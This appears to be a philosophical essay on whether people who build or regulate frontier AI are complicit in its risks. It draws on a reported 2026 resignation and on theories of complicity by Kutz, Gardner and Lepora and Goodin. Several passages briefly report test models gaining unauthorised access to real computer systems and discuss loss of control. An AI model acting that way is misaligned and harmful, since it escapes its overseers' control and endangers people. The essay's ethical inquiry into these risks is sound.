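# Moral Corruption and Complicity Among People Who Build or Govern Dangerous AI

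## The question, the people and the basic terms

Complicity is the responsibility a person bears, through taking part, for a wrong that someone else or a group commits. Moral corruption is a lasting change for the worse in a person's moral perception, reasoning, motives or conduct. Philosophers developed both ideas by studying older cases, such as accomplices to crimes, scientists in weapons programmes, and politicians who order wrongful acts for good reasons. The ideas also apply to people who build or govern dangerous AI, meaning AI systems whose development or use carries a serious risk of grave harm to people who have not agreed to bear it. Most of these people work at or oversee a handful of frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known). Their case is odd because many of them say the danger is real,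 and some even estimate its probability, yet they continue the work.

### A resignation, and two colleagues who stayed

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and posted his reasons on X. He had worked for three years, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic, on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text. His thread, which the Hindustan Times reprinted in *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence here means AI that far outperforms people at almost any intellectual task. Coxon wrote that executives and senior researchers play down their private fears when they talk to the press. He also explained why he thought people kept building the technology despite the danger. He thought many people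 at OpenAI had not absorbed the stakes, while people at Anthropic had, but had concluded that nobody else would act responsibly, "so they must do it themselves, despite the risk".

In a Wall Street Journal interview, which Common Dreams quoted in *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*, he said that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety and had found its efforts earnest. But he now believed that no company could develop such systems responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, as Axios reported in *Scoop* (2026), but he worried that people under pressure to race would cut corners later. So his complaint is mostly a prediction, plus a judgment about who has the right to take the risk.

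It is hard to tell how much Coxon gave up by leaving Anthropic. Staff must stay six months before they own any of their shares, and he told Axios that he left after four. He kept his shares in OpenAI. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he joined only in July, and critics who put his stay at six weeks. Either way, leaving then was expensive. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that it had filed its registration document with the US securities regulator by 27 October. Giving up money is decent evidence that he means what he says, but not that he is right about the technology.

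Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that night. He wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. He thought the risk from present models was low but feared AI systems that improve their own successors. Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that concern generally rises with seniority. Marks said the decision to continue came from "a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief" that less responsible developers would otherwise win the race. His account is less flattering to Anthropic than Coxon's, which mentioned only the race.

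Neither Hubinger nor Marks resigned. As The Next Web explained in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon had decided that the reasoning about competitors was not good enough to keep working under, and Hubinger had decided that it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came to the same conclusion as Hubinger. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, a day after publishing an essay that distinguished pacing AI development from halting it. paddo interprets this as a way to stay in control. A kinder reading is that Amodei sincerely thinks a careful company at the front lowers the total risk. Nothing in the exchange settles which reading is correct.

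Many informed people think all of them are wrong about the danger. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, considers complete extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, though he takes AI-assisted attacks on infrastructure seriously. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but found his picture of the thinking inside the companies plausible, according to *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* in Talking Points Memo. Hubinger's 10% is one man's estimate of an event without precedent, but it is not far from other specialists' estimates. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers that Nolan cites, the typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was about losing control of advanced systems.

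The moral inquiry depends less than one might expect on who is right about the danger. Suppose a hunter fires at a shape that he thinks has a one in ten chance of being a person, and it turns out to be a log. He killed no one, but he acted terribly. Someone who sincerely believes Hubinger's figure and helps to bring the danger closer needs a justification that fits that belief, even if the belief is mistaken. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) mentions critics who say the warnings are hype to raise valuations. If they are right, the fault is deception rather than recklessness.

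### Responsibility, character and policy

Public reaction to the thread mixed several questions together. Anna Wang, who works at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that there was no viable scientific plan for the risks. In *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Zeteo asked whether she bore some personal responsibility. Whether she would be partly responsible for any resulting harm depends on how a person can share in what others do.

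When Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards research team in February 2026, he wrote in a farewell post that it is hard to let values govern actions, and that he had seen this "within myself" as well as in the organisation. The Decoder quoted the post in *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*. Lambert makes a related claim, that life in a company with what he calls "a religious energy" will distort anyone's understanding of technical progress. Both claims are about how the work affects the people who do it, but one man's testimony and one outsider's impression are thin evidence, and neither establishes a lasting change in anyone's character.

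Moral corruption and complicity can occur separately. A researcher might understand the risks when she takes the job, hate the work, stay as honest as she was, and still share responsibility for a disaster. Another might become a worse person by learning over five years not to look at certain test results, even if the models turn out to be harmless.

People who accept these facts could still disagree about what to do. Some might grant that builders share responsibility, and even that the work coarsens them, but hold that society should build the systems because the benefits are large enough. Others might think a decision to build is worse if it predictably damages the judgment of the people in charge of a dangerous technology. In a final post, Coxon told researchers they could either keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

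### Who controls what

Engineers and researchers control their own labour. They design and run the training, choose which unexpected results to investigate, and decide what to tell their managers and, within limits, the public. Very few can stop a release alone, but they have more influence together. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development (Nolan counts more than 1,300).

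A small number of executives decide which models to train, when to sell them and what outsiders may inspect, though investors and competitors put pressure on them. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their models broke into real computer systems during tests. On 28 August, OpenAI then began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than Astra, the most capable model it had released.

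Officials, meaning legislators, regulators and the staff of government agencies, can in principle forbid what executives want, and sometimes do. The Next Web reports that in June 2026 the White House invoked national security authority to force two Anthropic models offline worldwide. Officials' main limitation is a lack of information. The congressman Greg Casar (2026) complained to Anthropic that nobody outside the company could evaluate its claim that production safeguards would have prevented three of its incidents, because it was withholding the logs. This matters for blame, since a person who could not have known is less responsible than one who knew or could have insisted on finding out.

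### Three kinds of harm

In misuse, a customer or a state uses the system to do something wrong. For example, a terrorist group might get help with a pathogen, a criminal gang with a cyberattack, or a government with the surveillance of dissidents. The person or body that commits the main wrong is the principal, and the builder is a supplier. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, raises this point as an objection to the alarm about AI. If an engineered virus kills people, he argues, the direct hazard is the virus, and anyone serious about it should also be asking for stronger public health institutions. That seems right about where to spend money, but it does not clear the supplier of blame.

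Unlike misuse, accidents and loss of control can happen without any customer intending harm. An accident may be as ordinary as a faulty model in a hospital's software. Loss of control means that a system acts against the wishes of the people running it and they cannot readily stop it. In summer 2026, models under test gained unauthorised access to real systems, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. These incidents were small cases of the kind that Hubinger fears on a large scale. When no user intended harm, responsibility falls on the people who built, tested, released or approved the system.

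Harm from lawful use is the least dramatic of these, and responsibility for it is perhaps the hardest to assign. Critics say talk of extinction distracts from present problems such as job displacement and the erosion of privacy, as Tom's Guide noted in *How AI 'Could kill us all'*. A firm that replaces its clerks with software breaks no law, and its customers may be better off. There may be grave losses without a single wrong act in the chain, so it is unclear whether there is anything to be complicit in.

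### Can a risk wrong someone if nothing happens?

Most of the harm in dispute has not happened and may never happen. But suppose someone holds a revolver with one of its ten chambers loaded to a sleeping stranger's head and pulls the trigger, and the gun doesn't fire. The stranger wakes up unhurt and never learns of it. Almost everyone thinks the shooter still wronged him.

Philosophers disagree about why. One view is that the shooter made a decision that was the stranger's to make. John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that imposing a risk on people wrongs them by reducing their autonomy, because it closes off safe options they would otherwise have had. Sven Ove Hansson appealed to fairness in a 2003 paper, arguing that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. On any of these accounts, a frontier AI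 company could wrong people today, before its systems hurt anyone. The journalist Derek Thompson makes a popular version of the argument when he asks what right a private business has to build AI for profit if executives think it may be as dangerous as nuclear weapons.

The opposing view, which has considerable support, is that imposing a risk wrongs nobody if the benefits justify it. Every driver endangers pedestrians. If people had a right against all risk to which they had not consented, any one person could veto electricity, aviation and most of medicine. If advanced AI would cut everyone's chance of dying early from disease by more than it raised their chance of dying from AI, each person would have a self-interested reason to accept the risk in advance. On this view, a person who turned out to be unlucky would have no complaint against those who imposed the risk, because they had improved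 her overall chances.

This argument works for driving, but for AI it needs more than its defenders usually supply. The benefits must reach the people who bear the risk, and there must be no safer way to get them, such as going more slowly. Coxon pressed this second condition when he demanded "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". Someone who doesn't stand to profit should also check the calculations. The size of the risk matters too. Hubinger's 10% chance over ten years comes to about 1% a year. Roughly 40,000 of some 340 million Americans die on the road each year, a yearly risk of about 1 in 8,500. On Hubinger's number, the companies would therefore be exposing every person alive to roughly ninety times the danger of American roads, which is hard to see as an ordinary risk of modern life. On Lambert's number, the risk might well be an ordinary one,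 so anyone defending the companies this way has to argue about the probability as well as the principle.

### Three terms for weighing a choice

A pro tanto reason counts for or against an act, but other reasons can outweigh it. If a training run endangers strangers, that is a pro tanto reason against it. The reason still counts when it is outweighed, just as a promise still counts when a medical emergency justifies breaking it.

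A moral constraint is a limit on what someone may do even for the sake of a better outcome. In the standard example, a surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for his organs, even to save five patients. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), called such limits "side constraints" because they restrict the pursuit of goals and are not themselves goals to maximise. Many philosophers allow that a constraint gives way when enough is at stake, and when the stakes are as large as human survival, that exception could largely decide the matter. One of the main disagreements between critics and defenders of AI work is whether gambling with other people's lives breaches a constraint or is only opposed by a heavy pro tanto reason, which other reasons can outweigh.

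The counterfactual effect of an act is the difference it makes compared with its absence. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% if a certain engineer takes a job and 9.99% if she does not (the figures are invented). Her counterfactual effect is one hundredth of a percentage point, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths if eight billion people are exposed. Taking the job could instead lower the risk if her presence makes the systems safer, or barely change it if someone just as good would take her place. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, was thinking in these terms when he wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduced, that he would burn his equity for a 1% higher chance of surviving. A constraint applies whatever the counterfactual effect, so the surgeon may not kill the visitor even if a colleague certainly would.

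### Petra, Callum and Denise

Three invented people make these distinctions easier to test. Petra trains large models at a frontier AI company. She thinks there is about a 5% chance of catastrophe, likes the work, is very good at it, and has shares that vest over the next two years. Callum is a safety researcher at the same company. He joined to make the models less dangerous, and he does this by finding faults, which the company fixes. The repaired models are also easier to sell, and the revenue pays for Petra's next training run.

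Denise is an official who approves deployment. Her post is partly imaginary because she can refuse approval, whereas the review framework the US government drew up in August 2026 was still voluntary in mid-September, by paddo's account. She has three weeks, a small staff, and test results from Callum's team, but no access to the raw logs. Her superiors would like her to approve the deployment.

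## Complicity: sharing responsibility for what others do

Petra trained a model that Callum repaired and Denise approved. If it later does great harm, each of them can point to hundreds of others whose work mattered as much, and can add, perhaps truthfully, that the model would have been released anyway. Being one of many weakens a person's sense of responsibility, an effect psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Philosophers who write about complicity disagree about whether it also weakens the responsibility itself.

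Theories of complicity also need to limit who counts as complicit. A principal, the person who commits the wrong, must do something fairly specific, such as burn a house or rob a bank. But Christopher Kutz (2007), in *Causeless complicity*, points out that almost anything can count as helping him. Even the baker who sold the robber his breakfast helped him, in a way. Kutz draws the line mainly by what the helper intended, while John Gardner looks first at what the help caused. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin consider both what the help might have caused and what the helper knew or should have known.

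### Taking part in what a group does

In February 1945, Allied bombers set off a firestorm in Dresden that killed up to 25,000 people, according to a commission of historians that reported in 2010. The legal philosopher Christopher Kutz made the raid a leading example in his book *Complicity* (2000). *Christopher Kutz on Complicity*, Peter Levine's account of a talk Kutz gave on the book, puts the force at 1,000 aircraft and 8,000 crewmen, with many thousands more people planning and supporting the raid. Levine says that just as many people would have died if 999 planes had flown, so every crewman could say that he had made no difference. But if people are responsible only for the difference they make, nobody is responsible for the firestorm. Kutz calls this "the disappearance of individual accountability" in *Moral Accountability and Collective Action* (2000), the chapter that introduces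 the problem.

Kutz solves this by dropping the requirement that a person make a difference. Under his account, someone who intentionally takes part in what a group does is accountable for it, however little he added. He needs only what Kutz calls a participatory intention, an intention to do his part in a collective act. The navigator who guided his plane to Dresden is accountable for the raid because he meant to do his part in it.

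In *Complicitous Accountability* (2000), Kutz treats participation only as a threshold for accountability, and thinks that what a person owes beyond it depends on his position and his relation to the victims. Levine would not accuse a single crewman of homicide, but he thinks the crewmen owed regret, remembrance and some self-scrutiny. He also thinks there would be something wrong with a man who said he didn't care because the numbers would have been the same.

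Employees are participants too. In a later chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz lists employment with conspiracy and contract among the common pursuits that link people in this way. Levine also includes shareholders, even those who had no reason to know that their company's negligence was killing people. That seems to go too far. If Anthropic sells shares to the public, many people with pension funds will own a little of it without having chosen to, and a theory on which they all share in its wrongs fails to distinguish them from Petra.

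Kutz acknowledges that his principle does not apply in the usual way to drivers who pollute a city, because they have no common project. He also treats helping a wrongdoer without meaning to promote the wrong as a special case, which he calls facilitation. A company that sells a general model to a fraudster facilitates the fraud in this sense. Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, extends Kutz's principle to people who take part knowingly.

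### Contributing to what a principal does

Gardner, who was professor of jurisprudence at Oxford, thought that Kutz gave up on causation too quickly. In *Complicity and Causality* (2007), he argues that principals and accomplices both change the world, and that accomplices do so through principals. A woman who pays a hitman to shoot her enemy causes the death, but the hitman is the killer, and she is responsible for her contribution to his act. Help that has no effect on the principal is a failed attempt at complicity, as a shot that misses is a failed attempt at murder. It may still be wrong, though the wrong is different from complicity.

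The hard case for Gardner is help that a wrongdoer uses but didn't need. Someone lends a burglar a crowbar, and the burglar uses it, though he could have broken in with his own. Gardner replies that the lender replaced a burglary he would have had no part in with one he contributed to. The two don't simply cancel out, because he is responsible only for the one he contributed to. He can cite preventing the other burglary as a justification only if he lent the crowbar in order to prevent it. Gardner gives much the same reply to arms dealers who argue that a rival would have made the sale.

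Kutz is not persuaded. By the same reasoning, a man who gives a murderer a red shirt to wear instead of a green one replaces one murder with another, but nobody would call that a contribution. Kutz prefers cases like Larkin's. Larkin, a New Zealander, overheard some men planning to break into a liquor store and stood guard outside without telling them. The court found that the burglary was over before he arrived, and convicted him only as an accessory after the fact. Kutz thinks that if Larkin had arrived in time and the police had never come, he would have been an accomplice, even though the burglars neither knew about him nor needed him. On this view, it is enough that his help was of a kind that could have contributed.

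Kutz and Gardner disagree less than the Dresden example suggests. A person can help cause something that would have happened without him. If two men push a car off a cliff and either could have done it alone, neither was necessary, but both pushed it off. Likewise, a crew whose bombs fed the firestorm helped cause it, so Gardner can hold them accountable along with everyone else. The two views differ over a crew whose bombs all fell in the river. Kutz would hold them accountable for the firestorm, while Gardner could say only that they tried to contribute to it.

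Most people who build AI are like the first crew, because their work goes into the product. But some training runs fail. If the company scrapped Petra's model and released another team's, she would have contributed nothing to that release on Gardner's account. On Kutz's account, she would still be a participant in what the company does.

### Grading the blame

In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) consider an aid agency whose food feeds hungry people but also a warlord who steals part of it. They argue that contributing to a wrong can be wrong in itself and still be the right thing to do, if it is the only way to achieve some greater good.

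They also separate several things that people lump together as complicity. Joseph Reagle's *Digital complicity* (2018) sets out their scheme and applies it to technology companies. Conniving at a wrong means tacitly assenting to it, and condoning it means forgiving it. Neither makes someone complicit unless it also contributes to the wrong, as when a thief steals again because he knows the neighbours will keep quiet. Collaboration, which means going along with a plan the wrongdoer made, is one form of complicity. Someone who shares in making the plan, or whose own act is part of the wrong, is a co-principal, which is worse than being an accomplice, other things being equal.

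The threshold for complicity is low. A helper need not share the wrongdoer's aims or act jointly with him, according to Lepora and Goodin. It is enough to contribute knowingly, or to contribute when one could and should have known. How much blame follows depends on four factors, which Lepora and Goodin list as the badness of the wrong, the helper's responsibility for what he did, the size of his contribution, and how far he shared the wrongdoer's purpose. Reagle gives their equation as

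CB = (RF × BF × CF) + (RF × SP)

where CB is the blame for complicity, RF the responsibility factor, BF the badness factor, CF the contribution factor and SP shared purpose. Responsibility multiplies everything, so a person with none gets no blame. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint has contributed to the robbery, and is complicit in their sense, but his blame is zero. A helper who hates what the principal is doing has an SP of zero and can still deserve a good deal of blame, because the other three factors remain.

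The badness factor measures how bad the wrong is, regardless of the wrongdoer's character. In one example, Sam threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim shoots a woman. Jim does the worse thing by shooting her, but Sam deserves more blame because only Jim acts under duress.

The equation works better as a checklist than as arithmetic, because badness has no unit. If a thousand employees each contribute a thousandth to human extinction, each one's blame depends entirely on the number chosen for how bad extinction is. Oddly, the equation doesn't multiply shared purpose by badness, so a lookout who fully shares a shoplifter's aims gets as much extra blame as one who fully shares a poisoner's.

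### Petra, Callum and Denise again

Suppose for the moment that the company wrongs the public by releasing its new model, whether or not a disaster follows.

Petra is the easiest of the three to classify. She means to do her part in producing the model, which is enough for complicity on Kutz's account. Gardner would call her an accomplice whose contribution passes through the executives who decide on release. Lepora and Goodin might go further and call her a co-principal, because training a dangerous model is arguably part of exposing people to it. If the wrong is the gamble, she also fully shares the purpose behind it, which is to release the model, even though neither she nor the company wants a catastrophe.

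They disagree more about Callum. He would be glad if the company released fewer models, but he makes his repairs knowing and intending that they will go into the product. Kutz would probably count both him and Petra as participants and say that they differ in what each owes. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Herlinde Pauer-Studer suggests another reason for the same verdict, which is that a person can be complicit because his professional role depends on the principles of the organisation he works in. Callum's job exists because the company intends to sell what he tests, and his private reasons for taking it don't change that.

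Gardner would consider those reasons first, because he thinks that at least some questions of justification come before the question of who is an accomplice. So if Callum contributes in order to prevent something worse, and does prevent it, he may not be an accomplice at all. Lepora and Goodin would say he is complicit and perhaps justified. The difference matters because, if Lepora and Goodin are right, Callum has done something to the people at risk that he should regret, and perhaps make up for, even if he would do it again.

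Denise does not belong to the company and has no share in its project, so Kutz's principle doesn't obviously apply to her. Gardner's account does apply, because nobody can release the model without her approval, and by approving she enables the release. Lepora and Goodin would call her contribution essential, because without it the release would not happen in any similar course of events. How much she is to blame then depends on what she could and should have known. She has not seen the raw logs, but she could refuse to approve anything until the company hands them over, so her ignorance is a poor excuse unless her superiors have made refusal impossible in practice.

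Kutz discusses a case closer to Denise's. After the September 11 attacks, lawyers in the US Justice Department wrote memoranda arguing that laws against torture did not protect many detainees. Kutz thinks many of the abuses would probably have happened anyway, and some may have come before the memoranda that excused them. He still regards the lawyers as tainted because they tried to provide cover for the policy. Denise is uncomfortably like them if she signs because her superiors want a signature to point to, but not if she is honestly trying to apply a standard.

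A colleague of hers who notices that the tests are thin, and keeps quiet because the file isn't his, neither joins in the release nor obviously causes it. *Silence as Complicity and Action as Silence* contains a similar example, a board member who knows about serious wrongdoing and never mentions it. The paper argues that people have duties about one another's deliberation, and that failing in such a duty is enough for complicity. This seems right about the board member, whose job is to object. It helps less with the colleague, because whether he is complicit depends on which duties to speak he has, and the paper largely leaves open what those duties are. Gardner could also count the colleague as complicit, since he allows that failing to prevent a wrong can make someone an accomplice, especially someone well placed to prevent it.

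### If the wrong is a risk, or isn't a wrong

A person can be complicit only in something wrong. If Amodei is right that a careful company at the front lowers the total risk, and if that makes the gamble permissible, there is no wrong for Petra to be complicit in. Showing that employees take part in what a company does cannot establish that the company acts wrongly. People who disagree about whether Petra is complicit usually do so because they disagree about whether her employer acts wrongly.

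Two engineers may do the same work with different beliefs about the risk. One believes Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, while the other has looked into the matter and thinks the danger is negligible. If the company is in fact acting wrongly, the worried engineer is more to blame on Lepora and Goodin's account, because she knew more. This seems to penalise candour, and it could tempt people to avoid the evidence. But Lepora and Goodin also blame people for what they should have found out, so an engineer gains nothing by avoiding it. Someone who inquired honestly and got it wrong does have an excuse, and plenty of people at AI companies may be in that position.

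Timing also matters when the wrong is a risk. For Gardner, Petra cannot be an accomplice to killings until somebody kills. Before then, she can be complicit in imposing the risk, if imposing it is a wrong. Kutz discusses an Alabama case of 1894 that fits AI rather well. Judge Tally knew that his brothers-in-law were on their way to kill Ross. He telegraphed an operator to hold back a message that would have warned Ross, and Ross died. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved him, but the court held that depriving him of a single chance of life was enough. Kutz thinks the court distorted the idea of causation, but he accepts the result because he thinks potential causation is enough.

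People who speed up AI development also remove chances of safety, because they leave less time to find a fault or pass a law. On the court's reasoning, one wouldn't have to prove that anyone would have used that time. But Tally wanted Ross dead, and it is far from clear that the principle holds without that intent, since almost everything people do removes some chance of safety for someone.

### When the system itself does the damage

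Accomplices and principals are normally both people. Suppose a model, acting against everyone's wishes, cuts the power to a hospital and patients die. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that most philosophers deny that AI systems can bear responsibility, because such systems lack freedom and cannot act for reasons. On that view the model cannot be a principal, so its makers cannot be its accomplices.

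The makers of a model that causes patients' deaths may be something worse than accomplices. Gardner, who was not writing about AI, distinguishes killing from other ways of contributing to a death. Roughly, a person kills someone if he causes the death and no killing by somebody else comes in between. A father who leaves a toddler locked in the house for a month without food kills her. If he instead fails to stop another person from poisoning her, he contributes to a killing by that person. If the model is not somebody, no other killer comes between the makers and the patients, so the makers are the principals. The use of an autonomous system would then concentrate human responsibility, although people often assume that such systems dilute it.

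The makers have one defence. An abnormal event can break the causal chain between an act and a death, and a company's lawyer might argue that the model's behaviour was abnormal enough to do so. This defence gets weaker each time someone at the company publicly warns of such behaviour, as Hubinger has, and the break-ins of summer 2026 weakened it further.

Within the company, if the executives who released the model are the principals, Petra contributed to what they did, and so did Callum if his repairs made the release possible. Denise's position is harder to judge. Buddeberg thinks that a human who supervises an AI system's decisions can be responsible for them only if she understands the system well enough, can weigh the moral and legal considerations, and has time to do it properly. The same conditions seem fair for an official who approves a model. Denise doesn't meet them, because she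 has only three weeks and no logs. A government that sets up her post this way does little to prevent a disaster, though it will have someone to blame if one happens.

### Uses that nobody intended

General-purpose models make complicity hard to assess because their makers intend few of the uses. *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility* (Trusilo and Danks, 2024) examines civilian AI that ends up in armed conflict. In one example, the defence contractor Palantir adapted an open 20-billion-parameter language model for a battlefield assistant that proposes courses of action. EleutherAI, which made the model, had shown no sign of designing it for war.

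Trusilo and Danks argue that developers are responsible for the uses they could reasonably have foreseen, even if they didn't intend them. A man who throws a rock at someone's head can't escape blame by refusing to think about where it will land. But if a villain has secretly built a machine that kills a stranger whenever you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds, you are not to blame if your breathing sets it off. Since everyone in the industry knows that AI has military uses, developers of civilian systems are more like the man with the rock.

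One objection to holding AI developers responsible for foreseeable misuse is that we don't hold hammer makers responsible for it. Trusilo and Danks reply that AI is different because it strengthens so many other technologies at once. This shows that the harm may be larger, but not that the developer can foresee any particular harm better. If developers had to answer for everything that "someone might misuse this" covers, they would be responsible for a very wide range of harms. A better way to limit their responsibility is to ask how specific their foresight was. If Callum's tests show that the model will guide a beginner through an attack on a certain kind of water plant, the company knows something that no hammer maker knows about his customers. Testing therefore makes a company more responsible. A company that doesn't test can still be responsible, because what counts is what it could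 have foreseen.

Trusilo and Danks argue that developers can reduce their responsibility by taking precautions. They recommend testing a system's capabilities from several perspectives, putting a digital watermark in the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and monitoring for use in conflict. Testing is the most useful of these before release. A watermark may help to trace a model after someone has misused it, but it won't prevent the misuse. Monitoring is practical when customers use the model on the company's own servers, but much less practical once the weights are public.

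Social media shows how foresight can fail. Chamath Palihapitiya, who had led user growth at Facebook, said in 2017 that he felt "tremendous guilt" about what the platform had done to public life. He and his colleagues had told one another that there probably weren't any really bad unintended consequences, though at the back of their minds they suspected otherwise. Reagle concludes that Facebook was complicit in spreading propaganda, although it never wanted to, and that its ignorance may have been negligent. He borrows an explanation from the sociologist Robert Merton, who wrote in 1936 that people can want one result so urgently that they stop considering others. AI companies may well want growth just as badly, but their own staff have published accounts of the possible consequences, so they would struggle to claim that nobody had thought of them.

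### Responsibility without blame

Some harms have no wrongdoer for anyone to assist, as when firms lawfully replace their clerks with software. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young studied a similar problem, the exploitation of workers in global supply chains. Buddeberg, who applies Young's ideas to AI, explains that Young thought responsibility had to mean more than liability, because anyone can escape liability by saying that he didn't know, that he was working for someone else, or that one person can't change a market.

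In Young's "social connection model", everyone whose actions help to produce an unjust structure, or who benefits from it, shares responsibility for changing it. This responsibility is forward-looking, so people must act together to change the structure but are not being blamed for it. Young thought that those with more power and privilege generally had to do more. A customer whose insurance is cheaper because the insurer sacked its clerks therefore has some responsibility, and Petra has more. Denise could act on hers by pressing for a fund to support displaced workers. Buddeberg adds that we are jointly responsible for continuing to question the norms that govern AI, together with the people it affects.

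Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), that Young's model lets people off too lightly. If someone has a responsibility to act and never does, at some point she has failed, and blame is the normal response to failure. That seems correct, and it means that people who had both the time and the means to act but didn't bear some liability. Young's model is also dangerously attractive to people who really are at fault. She meant it to supplement liability, so an executive who has overruled a safety test can't escape blame by saying that everyone is part of the system.

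### Does safety research prop up the companies?

Some critics charge, much more directly, that people like Callum keep the companies going through their work. One of them complained to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, because its job board listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic under AI safety, including a few in product engineering and IT support. He thought that companies use safety work to fend off stricter rules and attract idealistic recruits. He also thought that safety researchers who have no hope of keeping up with the growth of the systems play a role that is close to ceremonial. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings he had complained about.

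Coxon's career supports the point about recruits, since he joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and his work made models more capable. One case is weak evidence, but other talented people have presumably chosen an employer for the same reason.

A defender of the jobs asked whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety. He argued that even a researcher without much influence can keep track of what is going on and use that knowledge later in his career. People who build the systems may take the danger more seriously if they have lunch every day with someone who worries about it. Employees can also blow the whistle, which outsiders cannot. (Michael Davis has argued that their duty to do so comes from complicity.) And the politics inside a company may change, and then it helps to have the right people there already. The critic replied that he would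 have more hope if some of these employees spoke out about bad practice, and asked when they would do so if not now.

A safety researcher can put this fair challenge to himself. The defence works if his findings sometimes delay or change a release, but not if they only make the next release go more smoothly. So Callum should ask for examples of models that the company held back because of what his team discovered, and should decide in advance what result would make him refuse to help. The training pauses of summer 2026 show that evidence of danger can slow a company down, but those pauses came only after real break-ins, and a worrying chart from Callum's team may not have the same effect. Even if he passes his own test, he still has to weigh the risk he removes against the training runs that his repairs help to pay for. Nobody outside the company can make that comparison for him, and probably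 few people inside have tried.

### Should people shame AI workers?

In 2025 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, called on people who fear AI to say so plainly and with more courage. The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller answered that technical warnings were not enough. He wanted people to stigmatise the industry's leaders, researchers and investors as evil, including those who do safety work at the companies. After a period of shame, they could redeem themselves by exposing their former employers. Miller argued that most people judge how serious a threat is by how others treat the people creating it, so someone who says that a company is gambling with children's lives but goes to parties with its engineers doesn't sound as if he means it. He also thought that a decade of friendly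 persuasion had failed.

Several people who shared his view of the industry disagreed with him about the people in it. One thought it fair to call someone's work evil, but not the person, because the label makes it harder for them to change their mind gradually. Another had protested outside the companies and approved of some stigma, but was afraid of ruining someone's reputation and then turning out to be wrong. When the discussion moved on to Adolf Eichmann, an alignment researcher at OpenAI who had lost much of his extended family in the Holocaust called the comparison abhorrent and doubted that such tactics would deter anyone. Another participant told the researcher that, given the stakes, he should at least see how a sane person could believe he was doing enormous harm.

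Miller has a point about consistency, since it is strange to believe that a neighbour's job may kill everyone and never bring it up. But even the harshest verdict of complicity doesn't show that someone is evil. Lepora and Goodin grade the blame for particular acts, and calling Petra, Callum and the chief executive all "evil" ignores those grades. Neither side had much evidence about whether stigma works. Both drew comparisons with the slave trade, tobacco and campaigns for animal rights, where shame was one influence among many. Shame works best on people who care what the people shaming them think. In an AI company, those are mostly the people who already worry about the danger, so a successful campaign would probably drive out Callum well before it reached Petra.

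## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

If anyone asked Petra why she trains models that she thinks carry a 5% chance of catastrophe, she might well answer that someone else would do it if she didn't. In steps, her argument is:

1. Other people will build the technology whether or not I help.
2. So my help adds little or no harm.
3. So I may help, and if I am more careful than my replacement, it is good that I do.

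A person is replaceable when someone else would do much the same work if that person declined it. On Kutz's account, being replaceable doesn't stop Petra from being a participant. But a participant may still have acted rightly, which is what the argument is meant to show.

People who use this argument tend to conflate two claims, that they make no difference and that they make things better. An engineer who says she makes no difference is offering an excuse, which works only if she is interchangeable with the next applicant. If she is interchangeable in every respect, she can't also justify taking the job by saying she makes things better. She could consistently claim both if she were an ordinary engineer who is unusually careful, but she would then have to explain how her caution changes what the company does if, as she says, her engineering does not.

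The first step is also vague about when other people would build the technology. They may well build it within twenty years but not within two. If safety research and legislation take time, Petra needs to make the much bolder prediction that somebody would build it just as soon, and just as dangerously, without her.

### The weapons scientist

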